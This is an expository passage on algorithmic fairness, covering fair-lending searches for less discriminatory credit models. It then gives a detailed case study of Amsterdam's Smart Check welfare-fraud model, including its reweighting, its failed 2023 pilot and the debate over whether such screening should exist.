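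Many lenders already search for less discriminatory models. Researchers from the nonprofit Upturn and several other institutions interviewed 35 people who work in or around fair lending for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026). Many said they would look for an alternative if a model failed their firm's test for disparate impact. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest whose performance was within 1% or 2% of the best. Other searches were much less thorough. Participants also complained that regulators had never specified how to test for disparities.

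This uncertainty is a reasonable complaint, and the CFPB adds that it may discourage lenders from trying new methods. But a duty to make a reasonable search could reduce the uncertainty if regulators specified the measure of disparity, the permitted loss of performance and the data to use. A lender could then record its search before launch and rely on that record later. Without such a standard, the lender and its opponents can each choose the measure that favors their side.

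The objection about race is harder to answer. The CFPB fears that lenders will consider protected traits when designing their policies to avoid liability, which would defeat the purpose of the credit act. Supporters of searching can reply that the finished model need not use race or sex as an input, so applicants with the same records get the same decision, unlike under the separate thresholds in Broward County. But the lender still needs to know or estimate applicants' race to compare the models, and it picks one partly for its effect on racial groups. Some commenters asked the CFPB whether lenders may still use statistical estimates of group membership to check their own compliance. Anyone who thinks race should play no part even in choosing between equally accurate models will reject the search, however little accuracy the lender gives up.

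## Welfare fraud checks in Amsterdam: a fair and explainable model in the field

A lending model that is fairer on past applications may not be fairer to new applicants. Amsterdam's welfare office tested this in 2023 with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The first version was biased against foreigners. The city corrected this, but on live applications the corrected model was biased against Dutch people and women.

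The main article, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), is a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical results. The city shared its code and ran reporters' tests on data it could not release.

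### What the city wanted

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, says more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, be right more often, treat groups equally and explain each choice. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), it aimed more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since recipients must repay any money they weren't entitled to.

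Officials also wanted to avoid repeating a national scandal. Over six years, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk profiles. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that calculates a separate contribution to the score for each feature, and sometimes for pairs of features, and adds them up. Staff could therefore see how much an applicant's savings, for example, raised or lowered the score. Smart Check used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked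 whether the flag made sense, a second investigated and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's official public entry in the Algorithm Register.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, and the model learned to predict which cases had been "investigation-worthy".

### Choosing which errors to equalize

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures of fairness for the original model.

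| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model appears to have been harder on Dutch people by the measure in the second row, and harder on foreigners by the other three. The city decided to equalize the third measure, the false positive share, so that needless investigations would burden every group equally.

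That choice is less protective than it sounds. Dividing the third row by the fourth shows that 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data had nothing to investigate, compared with 40% of the others. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, the chance of a flag for someone whose file was in order would be 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch applicants.

### How reweighting works

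In 2022 the city tried the first model on recent applications. Investigators reviewed the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

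The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data, making some past cases count more than others when fitting the model. Suppose the data contain 100 past investigations of Western nationals, of which 40 were justified, and 100 of non-Western nationals, of which 60 were justified. A common formula chooses weights that bring the justified share in both groups to the overall rate of 50%.

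| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, justified | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, unjustified | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, justified | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, unjustified | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four kinds of case in the same directions. Nationality is not an input, so the weights can affect the scores only through features more common in one group. Suppose the 200 files fall into three types, and the model scores each type by its weighted share of justified cases.

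| Type of file | Western: justified, unjustified | Non-Western: justified, unjustified | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several addresses | 5, 5 | 30, 20 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Large savings | 20, 10 | 20, 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 15, 45 | 10, 10 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

With a threshold of 0.56, the first model flags people with several addresses or large savings. It wrongly flags 15 of the 100 Western nationals and 30 of the 100 others. After reweighting, having several addresses is no longer enough to be flagged, and the model wrongly flags 10 people in each group. But it also misses 35 justified cases that the first model caught.

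The real correction also worked on the test data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city did not try to correct the other differences, such as the one between men and women.

### The pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in the spring and summer of 2023. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than others. It also wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a difference the city had not looked for. The number of investigations rose instead of falling, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

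The city's own account is more favorable. According to its research platform, Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The dispute over performance is hard to settle because, as Lighthouse Reports points out, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

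Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but he accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in late November 2023, and the city council agreed with that decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

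### Why the correction did not last

The training data covered only people someone had chosen to investigate, a problem like the missing outcomes in New York's bail records. This may have caused the first model's bias. If caseworkers needlessly investigated Dutch people more often than foreigners, more of the files on Dutch people would show nothing wrong. A model trained on those files would learn that traits common among Dutch people were signs of a sound application, and would tend to flag foreigners instead. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would explain why the model's errors were the reverse of the caseworkers' for both nationality and sex.

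Reweighting removes the overall difference between groups in the training data, whether that difference came from prejudice, the choice of whom to investigate, or real differences in the applications. It does not identify which old labels were wrong. The city admitted that deciding what was worth investigating was partly subjective, and caseworkers may have judged some groups more harshly.

The people in the training data also differed from the people who apply. More than half of the past investigations were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 1.27 to 1. If half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 3% of new applications do, those odds fall to 1.27 × 3/97, a probability of about 4%. This assumes that cases deserving investigation look the same in both populations, and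 that the other cases do too. The model would then flag far too many people, as it seems to have done in the pilot.

A higher threshold could have fixed that, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. One possible cause is a change in who applies. In the invented example, suppose 45 of the next 100 Western applicants have large savings, compared with 24 of the next 100 non-Western applicants. If a third of those files are in order, as before, the unchanged model wrongly flags 15 Western applicants and 8 non-Western applicants.

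The gap between men and women in the pilot could also be due to chance. If the pilot had equal numbers of men and women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike. If it wrongly flagged 30% of the men and 36.6% of the women, the same 22% relative difference would be hard to explain by chance. The estimates before launch were uncertain too. The percentages for non-Dutch applicants in the first table are consistent with a sample of 345 people, 61 of whom the model wrongly flagged. The sampling error on that share is about two percentage points and the gap with Dutch applicants was only four, so the city may have partly corrected a difference that didn't exist.

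Each additional group makes fairness harder to achieve. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or migrant women in certain areas. Five yes-or-no traits define 32 groups, which would leave an average of 50 pilot applications in each. Correcting for one trait can also hurt people with another. After the reweighting, the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

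The measures can also conflict. The reweighting widened the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of result mathematically guaranteed when groups differ in how often they deserve investigation, but the theorems show only that the measures cannot all be equal at once. In the invented example, the reweighting narrows the gaps in flagging and false positive rates, while the share of wrong flags stays equal across groups.

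Using an explainable model did not prevent any of this. Reporters could see how Smart Check would score a made-up applicant, but the city had to investigate real people to find out whom it wrongly flagged.

### Whether to build it at all

Amsterdam also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, before the pilot and before anyone knew how the model would perform, the council advised the city to stop. It called the use of age discriminatory and complained of a lack of democratic control. It also argued that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project.

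Removing variables could not answer the objection about proportionality. A designer could add a penalty to the objective for each person the model profiles, but the penalty would be the same for every version that screens all applicants. If it outweighed the benefits of the best version, the city should not use any version, whatever weight it gave to fairness. The council went further and said that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights, which is a reason to reject such a trade-off altogether. But caseworkers already read every application, so the proportionality argument is stronger against the additional use of data than against screening itself.

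In November 2023, De Zwart also advised the city to stop. He argued that the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify it. He also questioned whether a government may use past behavior to judge what its citizens will do, and suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) similarly argues that even if COMPAS had equal error rates across races, people would still have to decide whether a state may jail someone for a crime they might commit. Narayanan would use fairness measures to diagnose problems in the whole system of decisions, never as constraints to satisfy.

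Loek Berkers, a data scientist on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the project was also a decision, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits algorithms, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. This is a good objection to stopping because of bias alone, since the model should be compared with the caseworkers, not with a perfect model. But it does not address the concern of the council, which wanted both people and software to treat applicants with less suspicion. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that the council had always called the existing process discriminatory.

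Asking the general public might not settle the dispute. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slower decision by staff and a faster one by AI with more wrongful rejections. Benefit recipients chose the AI less often than other people did. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when paid for accurate guesses. Weights based on the average citizen's answers could therefore misrepresent the views of the people the model screens.

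Amsterdam has not revived Smart Check, and Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Evidence from comparable systems is still scarce, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), which audits a public employment agency using five years of its decisions. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Dutch human rights institute, concludes that measurements and technical corrections are never enough to detect or prevent discrimination. One reason is that a model can satisfy a fairness constraint in many ways, few of which may serve the constraint's purpose. Nearly thirty Dutch organizations have since written a non-binding guideline on profiling algorithms, as Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* reports. Weerts told the magazine that algorithmic fraud detection should be possible in some cases,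 but that doing it properly costs so much that governments might do better to prevent fraud.
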